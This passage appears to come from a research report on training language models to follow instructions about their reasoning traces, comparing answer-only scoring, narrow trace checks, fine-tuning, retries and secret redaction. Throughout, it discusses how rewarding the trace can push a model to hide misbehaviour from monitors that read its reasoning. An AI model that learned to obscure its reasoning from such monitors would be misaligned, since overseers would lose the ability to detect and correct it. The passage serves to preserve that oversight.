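**Scoring only the answer** is the safest choice when developers rely on the trace to detect misbehaviour. It also suits most ordinary constraints, since a user who bans commas rarely cares about commas in the reasoning. Developers should still measure separately whether the trace follows instructions, and tell users that the model may ignore instructions about its reasoning. Scoring only the answer is a poor fit for confidential data because the trace may leak what the answer leaves out.

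Scoring a few narrow properties of the trace makes sense when users need them and code can check them. The obvious candidates are language, length and exact copies of known secrets. A program that detects French doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so it puts less pressure on the model to hide anything than a judge that rates the reasoning would. PARIF's consistency reward puts broader pressure on the trace because it depends on how well the whole trace predicts the answer.

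A small weight on the trace reward doesn't guarantee weak pressure on the trace, because GRPO's normalisation can turn a tiny bonus into a full-strength update. This can happen with PARIF's consistency scores. Limiting the share of training prompts that have trace constraints is a more dependable way to reduce the pressure. The developer can also test whether the trace reveals misbehaviour, both before and after training. OpenAI has released datasets and code for such tests, partly so that others can try new training methods.

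**Acting on the trace without rewarding it** avoids reinforcement learning pressure on the trace. Supervised fine-tuning is one way to do this, but the results above show a large drop in accuracy. It may also make the trace less faithful, because the model learns from rewritten reasoning that didn't produce the accompanying answers. Neither fine-tuning experiment measured faithfulness.

A program can also check the trace and prompt the model to try again. In *ReasonIF*, a second attempt raised trace compliance by an average of 16.6 points, although every model remained below 45%. Much of the gain came from the word limit, because models often wrote shorter traces on the second attempt.

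A program can replace known secrets in the trace with placeholders before the model writes its answer. Green and colleagues' method, RANA, does this and raised Qwen3-8B's PasswordEval privacy score from 41.1% to 99.9%, compared with 85.1% for Staged Decoding. But the model gave the information to users with the right password only 70.6% of the time, down from 80.1%. RANA also had a list of every secret in the test, which a real system would often lack. Where such a list exists, as with the name in a patient's record, replacing the secrets is more reliable than training the model not to write them. If a student only wants to read the working in French, translating the finished trace would leave the original intact for monitoring.
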